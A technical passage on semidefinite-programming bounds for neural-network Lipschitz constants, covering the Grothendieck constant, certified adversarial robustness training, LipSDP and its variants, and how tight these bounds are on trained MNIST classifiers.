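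Jean-Louis Krivine found a way to cancel them in 1977. Before rounding, he replaced the vectors with new unit vectors whose inner products are sin(cr), for a constant c. Rounding the new vectors gives an average of (2/π)cr, so every term of the objective shrinks by the same factor. The power series for the sine has terms of alternating sign, which the construction puts into the vectors on one side only. This works because the objective never multiplies two vectors from the same side. The new vectors have length 1 when sinh(c) = 1, so c = ln(1 + √2) and

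K_G ≤ π/(2 ln(1 + √2)) ≈ 1.7822.

Krivine conjectured that this was the exact value. Braverman, Makarychev, Makarychev and Naor disproved the conjecture in 2011 by using a curved boundary in part of the rounding, but did not say how much smaller the constant is. The best lower bound stayed near 1.677 for decades.

In August 2026, Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved

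6π/11 ≈ 1.7135 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7819.

This lower bound comes from a limit on rounding, whereas earlier ones came from explicit matrices with a large gap. Naor and Regev had proved that mixtures of Krivine-style schemes, in high enough dimension, come arbitrarily close to K_G. For any single scheme, the average product of the rounded signs is (2/π)(b₁r + b₃r³ + …), and Saha and colleagues show that b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6. A scheme with a large linear term therefore has a cubic term that it must cancel, and this cancellation limits how well any scheme can do.

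An AI research system found the lower bound, as Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*. The system paired a reasoning model with a coding agent and ran for about 240 sessions between 16 June and 24 July, at an estimated cost of $5,400 for the reasoning model. It first searched for better upper bounds and stalled. Human operators noticed that the failed constructions all had the same trade-off, and asked the system to prove that the trade-off was unavoidable. The upper bound came earlier, from conversations with GPT-5.5-Pro.

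Two papers from October 2026 narrowed the range further. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved 1.773 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7799, also with AI tools, and their numerical search suggests a value of about 1.779. They could not prove bounds tight enough to confirm that value, partly because a lower bound on K_G requires proving an upper bound on the infinity-to-1 norm of a hard instance, which is the same kind of problem as certifying a network. Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, proved with computer assistance that K_G is below 1.77987164.

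These improvements leave the computed bound for any given network unchanged. They only sharpen the guarantee on how far that bound can be from L∞:

| | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Lipschitz constant | ½‖Â‖∞→2 | ½‖Â‖∞→1 |
| Rows in the SDP matrix | n + 1 | m + n + 1 |
| Largest possible overestimate | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | K_G, between 1.773 and 1.780 |
| Largest loss in certified radius | 20% | 44% |

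No other efficient method can guarantee a better factor in the ℓ∞ column either. In 2009, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proved that approximating the infinity-to-1 norm to within any constant factor below K_G is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. In October 2026, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported a proof of the conjecture by an unreleased OpenAI model, along with its certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. With that proof, the hardness result no longer depends on an unproven conjecture. It also applies to networks, because the network that computes ‖Aᵀx‖₁ has ‖A‖∞→1 as its Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ perturbations.

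### Training against the certificate

The SDP for L∞ was in use before anyone had worked out its guarantee for networks. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) derived it by bounding the gradient over all slopes between 0 and 1, as above, and relaxing the resulting quadratic program. Wang and colleagues checked that the two SDPs always give the same value. The relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues had treated as a heuristic is therefore within a factor K_G of the formal constant.

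The 2018 paper also made the certificate part of training. A network trained in the usual way may have such a large L∞ that the certified radii are useless, so it would help to penalise the SDP bound during training. Solving an SDP at every training step would be far too slow, because a general-purpose solver took about 10 minutes for each pair of classes, or about 8 hours for the 45 pairs among ten digits.

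Raghunathan and colleagues solved this problem with a form of the dual that has no constraints. Let D = m + n + 1, and let Q be the symmetric D-by-D matrix for which L∞ is a quarter of the maximum of zᵀQz over sign vectors z. For any vector c with D entries and any PSD matrix P with diagonal entries at most 1,

tr(QP) = tr((Q − diag(c))P) + Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ ≤ D · λ⁺(Q − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative. The inequality holds because the trace of P is at most D. Dividing the right-hand side by 4 gives an upper bound on L∞ for every c, and the best c gives the SDP's optimum. The eigenvalue term does the same job as the earlier shift that repairs a slightly invalid certificate.

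Since any c is allowed, gradient descent can adjust c and the network's weights together. The training objective is the ordinary classification loss plus, for each pair of classes, a multiple of the right-hand side above. The gradient of each added term requires only the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. Each training step picks one class at random and uses the nine pairs that include it, so the step needs nine eigenvectors. The final c certifies the trained network, and in the experiments this certificate was almost as tight as the one from solving the SDP fully.

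Some pairs of digits limited the certified radius much more often than others, so penalising all pairs equally was wasteful. Weighting each pair by how often it limited the radius improved both the certificate and the accuracy under attack.

Training against an upper bound on the worst-case loss has an advantage over training against attacks. An attack gives a lower bound on that loss, so minimising it may lead to networks on which the attack happens to work badly. An upper bound overstates the loss of networks on which it is loose, so minimising it moves training away from them.

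Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 500 hidden units, so Q had 1,285 rows. The trained network misclassified 4.2% of unperturbed test images. When each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the certificate guaranteed that no attack could raise the error above 35%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to 16%, so the true worst-case error was between 16% and 35%.

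In 2018, the 35% bound on the SDP-trained network's error under any attack was one of the first meaningful guarantees of its kind. It was not the lowest, since Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, working in parallel, used linear programs to certify an error of at most 5.7% for a four-layer network. The more lasting result is that networks of the same size trained with simpler penalties, on the spectral or Frobenius norm, had errors above 35% under an actual attack.

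The certificate was much weaker on networks trained for other goals. A network trained on adversarial examples had 11% error under attack, but its SDP bound was far higher. The relaxation can inflate L∞ by at most 78%. Any further looseness comes from applying one worst-case gradient to every image, even when the hidden units produce a much smaller gradient near that image.

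## How are the bounds extended to deep networks?

The quickest way to bound a deep network is to bound each layer and multiply. Write a network with k hidden layers as

f(x) = Vσ(Wₖσ(… σ(W₁x + b₁) …) + bₖ),

where f(x) is the vector of class scores and V is the last weight matrix. With one hidden layer and one output, this gave ‖u‖₂ · ‖W‖∞→2. Each further matrix stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, so the Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is at most

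‖W₁‖∞→2 · ‖W₂‖2→2 · … · ‖Wₖ‖2→2 · ‖V‖2→2.

This product rule needs an SDP only for the first layer. It relies on the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of the composed functions, which Luo and colleagues prove for a single norm. Their proof also works with different norms, as long as each layer's input norm matches the previous layer's output norm.

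### Why the product grows loose with depth

Consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, in a network with one hidden layer, W₁ = diag(10, 1) and V = diag(1, 10), W₁ stretches only the first coordinate and V only the second, each by a factor of 10. With both hidden units on, the network multiplies its input by 10, and its Lipschitz constant is 10√2 ≈ 14.1. The product rule gives √101 × 10 ≈ 100.5. Each further pair of such layers multiplies the true constant by 10 and the product by 100, so the overestimate grows exponentially with depth.

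Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite published cases in which the product of norms was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. They also show that the bound can differ between networks that compute the same function with different weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, but can make the product of norms arbitrarily large.

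Rescaling can also shrink the product. In the example, dividing the first unit's incoming weights by 10 turns W₁ into the identity and V into 10 times the identity, and the product rule gives exactly 14.1. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer digit classifier with 100 units per layer, measuring perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. This lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. An SDP-based method reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes. Rescaling alone therefore achieved more than half of the SDP-based method's improvement.

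Rescaling can't remove all the looseness in the product rule, because the rule would hold for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that the ReLU never decreases. For f(x) = σ(3x) − σ(2x), the product rule gives a Lipschitz bound of √13 × √2 ≈ 5.1. Slopes between −1 and 1 would allow a Lipschitz constant of 5, but slopes between 0 and 1 allow at most 3.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes a compromise called loop transformation, which splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller slope. The ReLU is x/2 plus |x|/2, so for one hidden layer the bound becomes

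½‖VW₁‖ + ½‖V‖ · ‖W₁‖.

For σ(3x) − σ(2x), this bound is about 3.05, close to 3, the largest value possible under the slope limits. But in the example with two diagonal matrices, the bound for ℓ∞ perturbations is 57.3, still four times the true constant.

### One inequality for the whole network

A tighter bound follows a perturbation through all the layers together, as LipSDP does for one hidden layer. Let δ be the change in the input and hₗ the resulting change in the output of hidden layer l, with h₀ = δ. The inputs to layer l then change by zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁, and every unit i satisfies the same slope inequality as before:

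hₗᵢ(zₗᵢ − hₗᵢ) ≥ 0.

Give each of these inequalities a weight μₗᵢ ≥ 0. Give each pixel a weight yⱼ ≥ 0, which plays the same role as in a dual certificate and multiplies the limit δⱼ² ≤ ε² on that pixel. Now require

Σ yⱼδⱼ² − ‖Vhₖ‖₂² ≥ 2 Σ μₗᵢhₗᵢ(zₗᵢ − hₗᵢ) for all vectors δ, h₁, …, hₖ.

For any change that the network can actually produce, the right-hand side is non-negative and Vhₖ is the change in the scores. Hence

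‖Δf‖₂² ≤ Σ yⱼδⱼ² ≤ ε² · Σ yⱼ,

and √(Σ yⱼ) is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. As in LipSDP, minimising this bound over the weights is an SDP. With one hidden layer and T = diag(μ₁), the matrix that must be PSD is

[diag(y), −W₁ᵀT; −TW₁, 2T − VᵀV].

Each additional layer adds a row and a column of blocks to the matrix, and only neighbouring layers share a non-zero block. The matrix has one row per pixel and one per hidden unit.

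In the example with W₁ = diag(10, 1) and V = diag(1, 10), take y = (100, 100) and μ₁ = (1, 100). The left-hand side of the requirement minus the right-hand side is then

(10δ₁ − h₁)² + 100(δ₂ − h₂)²,

where h₁ and h₂ are the changes in the two units. This is never negative, and √200 ≈ 14.1 is the exact constant.

If the network has no hidden layers, the requirement is Σ yⱼδⱼ² ≥ ‖Vδ‖₂², the condition for a dual certificate of V. If the hidden layers are linear, both slope limits are 1, the inequality for each unit becomes −(hₗᵢ − zₗᵢ)² ≥ 0, and large enough weights μₗᵢ force hₗ arbitrarily close to zₗ. The SDP then has the same optimal value as the dual SDP for the single matrix VWₖ⋯W₁. Stacking linear layers therefore doesn't loosen the SDP bound, whereas each one can loosen the bound from the product rule.

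The joint SDP is also never worse than the product rule, even for ReLU networks. To see this, note that

2h(z − h) = z² − h² − (z − h)².

Let every unit in layer l have the same weight cₗ, with cₖ = ‖V‖²2→2 and cₗ₋₁ = cₗ‖Wₗ‖²2→2, and let y be c₁ times a dual certificate of W₁. The requirement then holds term by term, and √(Σ yⱼ) is the product-rule bound with the SDP bound as its first factor. The product rule discards the term (z − h)², which the joint SDP can use. Rescaling a hidden unit only changes the scale of its μₗᵢ, so the joint SDP is at least as good as the product rule applied after the best possible rescaling.

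### One output or many

Wang and colleagues published the multi-layer program for ℓ∞ perturbations in 2022, but only for a network with a single output. Their program bounds the change in the output directly instead of its square. With output weights u in place of V, it minimises ½(a + Σ tⱼ) over numbers a and pixel weights tⱼ such that, for every number s and all δ and h,

2s · uhₖ ≤ as² + Σ tⱼδⱼ² − (the weighted slope terms).

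The condition is hardest to satisfy when s = uhₖ/a. Substituting this value and multiplying by a gives the requirement above, with yⱼ = atⱼ. Since ½(a + Σ tⱼ) is at least √(aΣ tⱼ), with equality when a = Σ tⱼ, the two programs have the same optimal value.

The papers that build on LipSDP allow a vector of outputs, but they measure the perturbation in the ℓ2 norm and so give every pixel the same weight. Neither line of work writes out the program for ℓ∞ inputs and vector outputs. That program combines published parts, and the derivation above proves that its bound is valid.

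For a classifier, the vector version needs one SDP for the whole network, but the margin rule then reduces the certified radius by a factor of √2. The single-output version needs one SDP for every pair of classes, or 499,500 for a thousand classes. Its radius is never smaller than the vector version's, because doubling all the weights of a vector certificate gives a valid certificate for the gap between any two scores.

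### The error in LipSDP-Network

LipSDP originally came in three versions. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight μ per layer and LipSDP-Neuron one per unit, as above. LipSDP-Network, the most precise, also used an inequality for every pair of units:

(h₁ − h₂)((z₁ − z₂) − (h₁ − h₂)) ≥ 0.

Because both units apply the same ReLU, the difference between their outputs at any one network input lies between 0 and the difference between the units' own inputs. This need not hold for the difference between h₁ and h₂, which are changes between two network inputs, because the two units can start from different points on the ReLU's graph. For example, one may be on while the other is off.

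A network with one input shows how the pairwise inequality can produce a wrong bound. Let f(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1. Both hidden units receive the same change δ, so z₁ − z₂ = 0 and the pairwise inequality becomes −(h₁ − h₂)² ≥ 0. This forces the changes in their outputs, h₁ and h₂, to be equal, so the network's output can't change and the program returns a Lipschitz constant of 0. Certification based on this constant would classify every input as safe against perturbations of any size.

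In their original paper, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the tightest relaxation gave values almost equal to a simple lower bound on the constant. This closeness is not evidence that the relaxation is valid, since an invalid program can also give values near the lower bound. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that using only one weight per unit avoids the known counterexamples. The derivation above explains why, since each of its inequalities involves a single unit and holds for every pair of inputs.

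### What depth costs

The constant-factor guarantees of √(π/2) and K_G cover networks with one hidden layer and one output, and no such guarantee is known for deeper networks. With one hidden layer, rounding works because the problem involves only pairs of signs, and the SDP has an inner product for every pair. With two hidden layers, each term of the gradient contains one on/off variable from each layer, and the ℓ1 norm multiplies the term by a sign for its pixel. The problem then involves products of three variables, which pairwise inner products don't determine.

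Wang and colleagues point out that finding the largest set of unconnected vertices in a graph is a special case of maximising a polynomial over a cube, and that no efficient algorithm can approximate it within a constant factor unless P = NP. Networks might still be easier than general polynomials, and they conjecture only that their SDP and LipSDP will be hard to improve on. In practice, the joint SDP can still give a much smaller bound than multiplying norms. On their eight-layer digit classifier, it was almost 10,000 times smaller.

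A further loss comes from ignoring the offsets. Consider a layer of eight ReLUs that computes

g(x) = σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1) + 2σ(x − 2) − … − 2σ(x − 7).

The graph of g is a zigzag with slope 1 or −1 for every x above 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But its formal constant is 8, because that constant allows the four units with weight −2 to be on while the others are off. Composing g with itself three times gives a network whose true constant is at most 1 and whose formal constant is 8³ = 512. The joint SDP can't go below the formal constant, because its inequalities allow every pattern of slopes between 0 and 1.

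Kuang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Changing only the offsets can move a layer's true constant between 0 and a value proportional to its width, so a method that ignores offsets can be exponentially loose in deep networks. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found similar growth in networks that approximate x² by composing a small network with itself. For one way of writing that small network, one of the bounds tested grew linearly and all the others grew exponentially. Kuang and colleagues also mention an October 2026 method by Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler that wraps an exponential-time search around an SDP to address some of these problems.

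### Larger networks

Solving the joint SDP with a general-purpose solver soon becomes impractical as the network grows. Abdeen and colleagues report that the computation scales with the cube of the number of hidden units, and memory usually runs out first. The oldest remedy is to split the network into pieces, solve an SDP for each and multiply the resulting bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues did this with five-layer pieces. The product rule then loosens the bound only at the cuts between pieces.

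The remaining methods in this part handle only ℓ2 perturbations, at least as published. Only neighbouring layers share a block in the matrix constraint, so Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This loses no accuracy and helps most when the network is deep.

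Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, judged that this still could not scale to practical image classifiers. They replaced the matrix constraint with an eigenvalue penalty, as Raghunathan and colleagues had done in training, so that gradient descent could run on a GPU. The penalty's multiplier ρ must be large enough, or the answer changes. To choose it, they added inequalities that the network already satisfies and that limit how far each unit can move. These inequalities cap the trace of the primal matrix, and setting ρ to that cap provably leaves the optimal bound unchanged.

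The results below are bounds on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of one class score:

| Network | Rows in the matrix | Product of norms | Interior-point solver | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 |

The interior-point solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 gigabytes. The eigenvalue method took 46 minutes and 60 gigabytes for the CIFAR-10 network. It succeeded largely because it started from a set of weights that reproduces the product of norms exactly. From a random start, the CIFAR-10 bound was still 1,732 when the run ended. Wang, Hu and colleagues also applied the method to AlexNet, an image classifier for full-sized photographs, by dividing the network into sub-networks. The bound was 73% below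 the product of norms, but that product may have been so large that the reduction is little evidence of a useful bound.

### Working through one layer at a time

Another way to save memory is to eliminate the layers in order. Start from the matrix M₁ = I, let Tₗ = diag(μₗ), and compute

Mₗ₊₁ = 2Tₗ − TₗWₗMₗ⁻¹WₗᵀTₗ.

If every Mₗ is positive definite, the weights are valid, and the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of VMₖ₊₁⁻¹Vᵀ. An input change of length at most 1 changes hidden layer l by a vector h in the ellipsoid hᵀMₗ₊₁h ≤ 1, and each step of the recursion computes the next layer's ellipsoid from the previous one. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) derive a recursion of this type in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* by treating the layers as successive time steps.

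The recursion is exact for given weights, but the best weights for one layer depend on all later layers. Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani's *ECLipsE* (2024) uses only the next layer to choose Tₗ, solving a small SDP so that the next weight matrix stretches the ellipsoid as little as possible. The computation grows linearly with depth, but the bound can be larger than LipSDP's. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, avoids SDPs by giving all units in a layer the same weight, 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WₗMₗ⁻¹Wₗᵀ. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE-Fast's running time and memory use barely change with depth, but its bounds are typically looser.

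Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that ECLipsE-Fast is one of many closed-form choices. Any positive weights are valid as long as

Tₗ⁻¹ − ½WₗMₗ⁻¹Wₗᵀ

is positive definite. One can multiply the ECLipsE-Fast weight by any number between 0 and 2, for example, or give each unit its own weight, based on the sum of the absolute values in its row of WₗMₗ⁻¹Wₗᵀ.

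The choice of formula can change the bound a great deal. For W₁ = diag(10, 1) and V = diag(1, 10), the true ℓ2 constant is 10 and the product of norms is 100. ECLipsE-Fast gives 70.9, and the best multiple of its weight gives 50.5. The row sums give T₁ = diag(0.01, 1), M₂ = diag(0.01, 1) and a bound of exactly 10. Diagonal matrices like these are ideal for the row sums, which may do worse on a dense weight matrix. Syed and Hu found no way to tell in advance which formula will give the smallest bound, so it is sensible to compute several and keep the smallest.

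*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) takes the offsets into account again by bounding the Lipschitz constant only within a ball around one input. At each layer, the method uses the weights chosen so far to bound how far each unit's input can move from its value at the centre. A ReLU that can't switch within that range has a fixed slope of 0 or 1, and narrower slope limits never make the optimal SDP bound worse. If no unit in a layer can switch, the method merges the layer with the next one by multiplying their matrices. For the zigzag function g and inputs within 0.3 of x = 0.5, only one unit is on and none can switch, so the local bound is 1 instead of 8.

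As the ball shrinks, Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds approach the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, the smallest value any valid bound could have. Their smaller test networks had 5 to 25 layers with 10 to 60 units each, but only five inputs. An image has thousands. A ball that contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε must have radius ε√n, where n is the number of inputs, and far more units may switch within a ball that large.

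### Using an ℓ2 method for ℓ∞ perturbations

Any of the global ℓ2 methods can produce an ℓ∞ bound if we first rescale the pixels. Let yⱼ be positive weights that add up to 1, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries √yⱼ. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, then ‖Dδ‖₂ ≤ ε. We can write f(x) = g(Dx), where g is the same network with first weight matrix W₁D⁻¹. Any upper bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of g therefore also bounds the Lipschitz constant of f from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. This is a Pietsch factorization with a whole network in place of the factor T. In the layer-by-layer recursion, it means starting from M₁ = diag(y) instead of the identity.

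Equal weights give the usual conversion, √n times the ℓ2 constant. The weights can also be found by solving the dual SDP for W₁ alone and dividing the solution by the sum of its entries. With these weights, any ℓ2 method at least as tight as the product of norms gives a bound no larger than the product rule's.

But the best weights also depend on the later layers. For W₁ = diag(10, 1), the dual SDP gives the weights (100, 1), because the first pixel affects the hidden layer much more than the second does. It affects the output no more than the second does, because V amplifies the second unit. With the weights (100, 1)/101, even the exact ℓ2 constant of g is 100.5, the same as the product rule. Equal weights give the true value, 14.1. When the full program is too large to solve, one can optimise y by gradient descent along with the other variables, or cut the network after the first few layers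 and optimise y only for the first piece, since the later pieces receive ℓ2 changes and need no pixel weights.

Kuang and colleagues question whether tighter bounds are the right goal when one can choose the network. They penalize the product of norms directly during training and replace each ReLU with a cosine and a sine, which together preserve the length of small changes. On MNIST, they compared their method with four ReLU designs whose ℓ2 bounds come from SDP conditions, at ten limits on the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits. With ordinary ReLUs, the same penalty beat the best of the four designs only at the three loosest limits, so much of the gain comes from the new activation. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit.

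## How tight are the bounds on trained networks?

On trained MNIST digit classifiers with one hidden layer, the SDP bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 27% too large for ℓ2 perturbations and at most 39% too large for ℓ∞ perturbations. With eight layers, it could be more than seven times too large. These figures come from Wang and colleagues, who implemented the SDPs in their tool GeoLIP.

Each network trained for ten passes through the data and classified more than 92% of the test images correctly. Five networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units. The other three were deeper, with 64 units in each hidden layer. The constants below are for one output, the score for the digit 8.

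The experiments compare the SDP bound with two other upper bounds, the product of the layers' norms and, for ℓ∞ perturbations only, LiPopt (Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher, 2020). For networks with 8 or 16 units, an exhaustive search over the on/off patterns gives the exact formal constant. For every network, the largest gradient norm among 200,000 random inputs gives a lower bound on the true constant.

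### One hidden layer

For ℓ2 perturbations, the results were:

| Hidden units | Product | SDP | Exact formal constant | Largest sampled gradient | SDP ÷ sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.035 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 1.001 |
| 16 | 13.936 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 8.795 | 1.001 |
| 64 | 22.501 | 12.573 | unknown | 11.901 | 1.056 |
| 128 | 30.972 | 15.205 | unknown | 13.030 | 1.167 |
| 256 | 35.716 | 18.590 | unknown | 14.610 | 1.272 |

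For ℓ∞ perturbations, they were:

| Hidden units | Product | LiPopt | SDP | Exact formal constant | Largest sampled gradient | SDP ÷ sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 412 | 180 | 142.19 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 579 | 259 | 185.18 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 1.057 |
| 64 | 1,208 | 510 | 287.60 | unknown | 253.89 | 1.133 |
| 128 | 2,004 | 780 | 346.27 | unknown | 266.22 | 1.301 |
| 256 | 2,697 | 1,012 | 425.04 | unknown | 306.98 | 1.385 |

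Where the exact value is known, the SDP bound is much tighter than its guarantee. The ℓ2 bound exceeds the exact value by at most 0.06%, compared with the 25% the theorem allows, and the ℓ∞ bound exceeds it by just under 6%, compared with 78%. In the ℓ∞ runs at 8 and 16 units, the sampled value equals the exact one, so some input produces the worst pattern and all of the excess comes from the SDP.

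LiPopt treats the gradient norm as a polynomial in the pixel signs and the on/off variables, and bounds that polynomial with a linear program. A higher degree gives a tighter bound but a much larger program. With 256 units, LiPopt at degree 2 took 45 minutes per class, while the SDP took 71 seconds, and LiPopt's bound was 2.4 times as large. Degree 3 would have needed at least 200 hours on the network with 8 units. LiPopt could not handle the deeper networks because the degree must be at least the number of layers.

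Multiplying any ℓ2 constant by √784 = 28 gives a valid ℓ∞ constant for these images, and this cruder method also beats LiPopt. If both tables describe the same networks, as the paper's comparison between them implies, converting the ℓ2 SDP bound at 256 units gives 521, about half of LiPopt's bound and a fifth of the ℓ∞ product. The direct ℓ∞ SDP lowers the bound by a further 18%, to 425.

The product of norms is much looser for ℓ∞ perturbations than for ℓ2. At 256 units, it is 8.8 times the largest sampled gradient for ℓ∞ and 2.4 times for ℓ2. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why training against the product has worked for ℓ2 robustness but not for ℓ∞.

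### Separating the SDP from the other sources of error

At 256 units, the ℓ2 ratio of 1.272 is above √(π/2) ≈ 1.253, the largest factor by which the SDP can overestimate the formal constant. The formal constant is therefore at least 18.590/1.253 ≈ 14.83, so some on/off pattern has a gradient norm at least that large. The largest sampled gradient norm is 14.610, so either no input produces that pattern or the 200,000 sampled inputs missed it.

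By this argument, patterns that the sampling missed account for only 1.5%. Their real share is probably larger, since the SDP was nearly exact on the small networks. Sampling can easily miss the worst pattern. With 16 units there are only 65,536 patterns, yet 200,000 samples in the ℓ2 experiment still fell slightly short of the maximum. With 256 units there are about 10⁷⁷ patterns.

Whether a pattern is impossible depends on which inputs we allow. With 256 hidden units and 784 pixels, every pattern probably occurs for some real vector, and incomplete sampling would then explain the rest of the gap. If we allow only vectors with pixel values in the permitted range, some patterns may be impossible.

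Rounding the SDP's solution to signs would limit the SDP's possible share at any width, but the published tables contain no such values.

The ℓ∞ ratios are all below K_G, which Wang and colleagues take as support for their guarantee. This support is weak because the guarantee concerns the formal constant, and the sampled value can be well below that constant. The ℓ2 ratio at 256 units exceeds its limit, but this does not contradict the ℓ2 guarantee.

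### Deeper networks

The deeper networks all have 64 units per hidden layer, so we can compare them with the 64-unit network above, which counts as two layers. For ℓ∞ perturbations:

| Layers | Product | SDP | Largest sampled gradient | SDP ÷ sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,208 | 288 | 254 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 9,024 | 529 | 312 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 14.2 million | 5,157 | 1,169 | 4.41 |
| 8 | 82.4 million | 8,327 | 1,131 | 7.37 |

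Between seven and eight layers, the SDP bound rises by 61% while the largest sampled gradient falls slightly. We can't tell how much of the 7.37 comes from the SDP, from impossible patterns or from poor sampling, because nobody knows the exact value and no approximation guarantee covers these networks.

Impossible activation patterns matter more in deeper networks, because later layers receive only what earlier layers can produce. Kuang and colleagues give the example σ(−1000σ(1000x)). The inner ReLU's output is never negative, so the outer ReLU's input is never positive, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The formal constant is a million because it allows both units to be on, and the SDP bound is at least as large.

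No efficient method can remove this kind of error from every network unless P = NP. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to approximate the true Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, even with a single input. The proof builds small subnetworks that evaluate logical clauses, which turns the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible into finding the network's steepest slope. The result needs more than one hidden layer, because a network with one input and one hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 linear pieces, and the slope of each can be checked.

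### From constants to radii

A Lipschitz constant means little until we compare it with the gap between class scores. Suppose that the ℓ∞ constants above applied to the gap between the top two classes, that pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that this gap is 10 at some image. This hypothetical gap would indicate a confident prediction, because softmax would make the top class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

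The certified radius is 10 divided by the constant. The table gives it in steps of 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image:

| Network | From the product | From the SDP | Upper limit for any global constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 256 units | 0.95 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 3 layers, 64 units each | 0.28 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 7 layers, 64 units each | 0.0002 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
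| 8 layers, 64 units each | 0.00003 | 0.31 | 2.3 |

The last column uses the largest sampled gradient, since no valid global constant can be smaller. A radius below one step is useless for 8-bit images, because any change to a pixel is at least one step. By this standard, the SDP bound is useful only for the two shallower networks, and the product bound is useless for all four.

The 2018 experiments on training against the certificate used changes of 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 steps. Certifying changes of this size with the SDP would require a gap of 42.5 on the 256-unit network and 833 on the eight-layer one. Even a perfect global constant would require gaps of at least 30.7 and 113, so a tighter relaxation alone would not certify the image with a gap of 10. That would require training a smoother network or no longer using the same constant for every image.

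### The cost of one constant for every image

A global Lipschitz constant has to bound the slope at the steepest point in the input space, but most images lie in flatter regions. Xu and Sivaranjani measured the effect on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on its derivative at the training images. At 20 test points, they computed local SDP-based bounds for ℓ2 balls with radii from 1/256 to 1/2 and applied the margin rule. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times what the product of norms (236.4) would give.

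The factor of 6.14 reflects two changes, from a product to an SDP and from a global constant to a local one. Xu and Sivaranjani give no global SDP bound for this network. On the three-layer MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues tested, an SDP-based global bound was smaller than the product by a factor of 1.5. If the same held here, using local constants would account for a factor of about 4, but the two networks differ in size, activation and training.

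The local bounds also varied more from point to point as the balls shrank. A global constant is the same for every image, so using it loses the most certified radius on images in the flattest regions.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments cover larger networks, but most compare upper bounds with one another and report no lower bound, so they show which method is tighter but not how close any method is to the true value. A lower bound would have taken little compute, since the gradient norm at any input is one.

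Syed and Hu computed global ℓ2 bounds for four three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 units per layer. The best of their closed-form bounds were between 17.3 and 19.0, did not grow steadily with width, and improved on ECLipsE-Fast by 3% to 8%. The formula based on row sums was the best of the set on random networks with up to 100 layers, but it was worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four trained networks. Rankings from random networks therefore may not hold for trained ones. This matters because most of the evidence about very deep networks comes from random weights.

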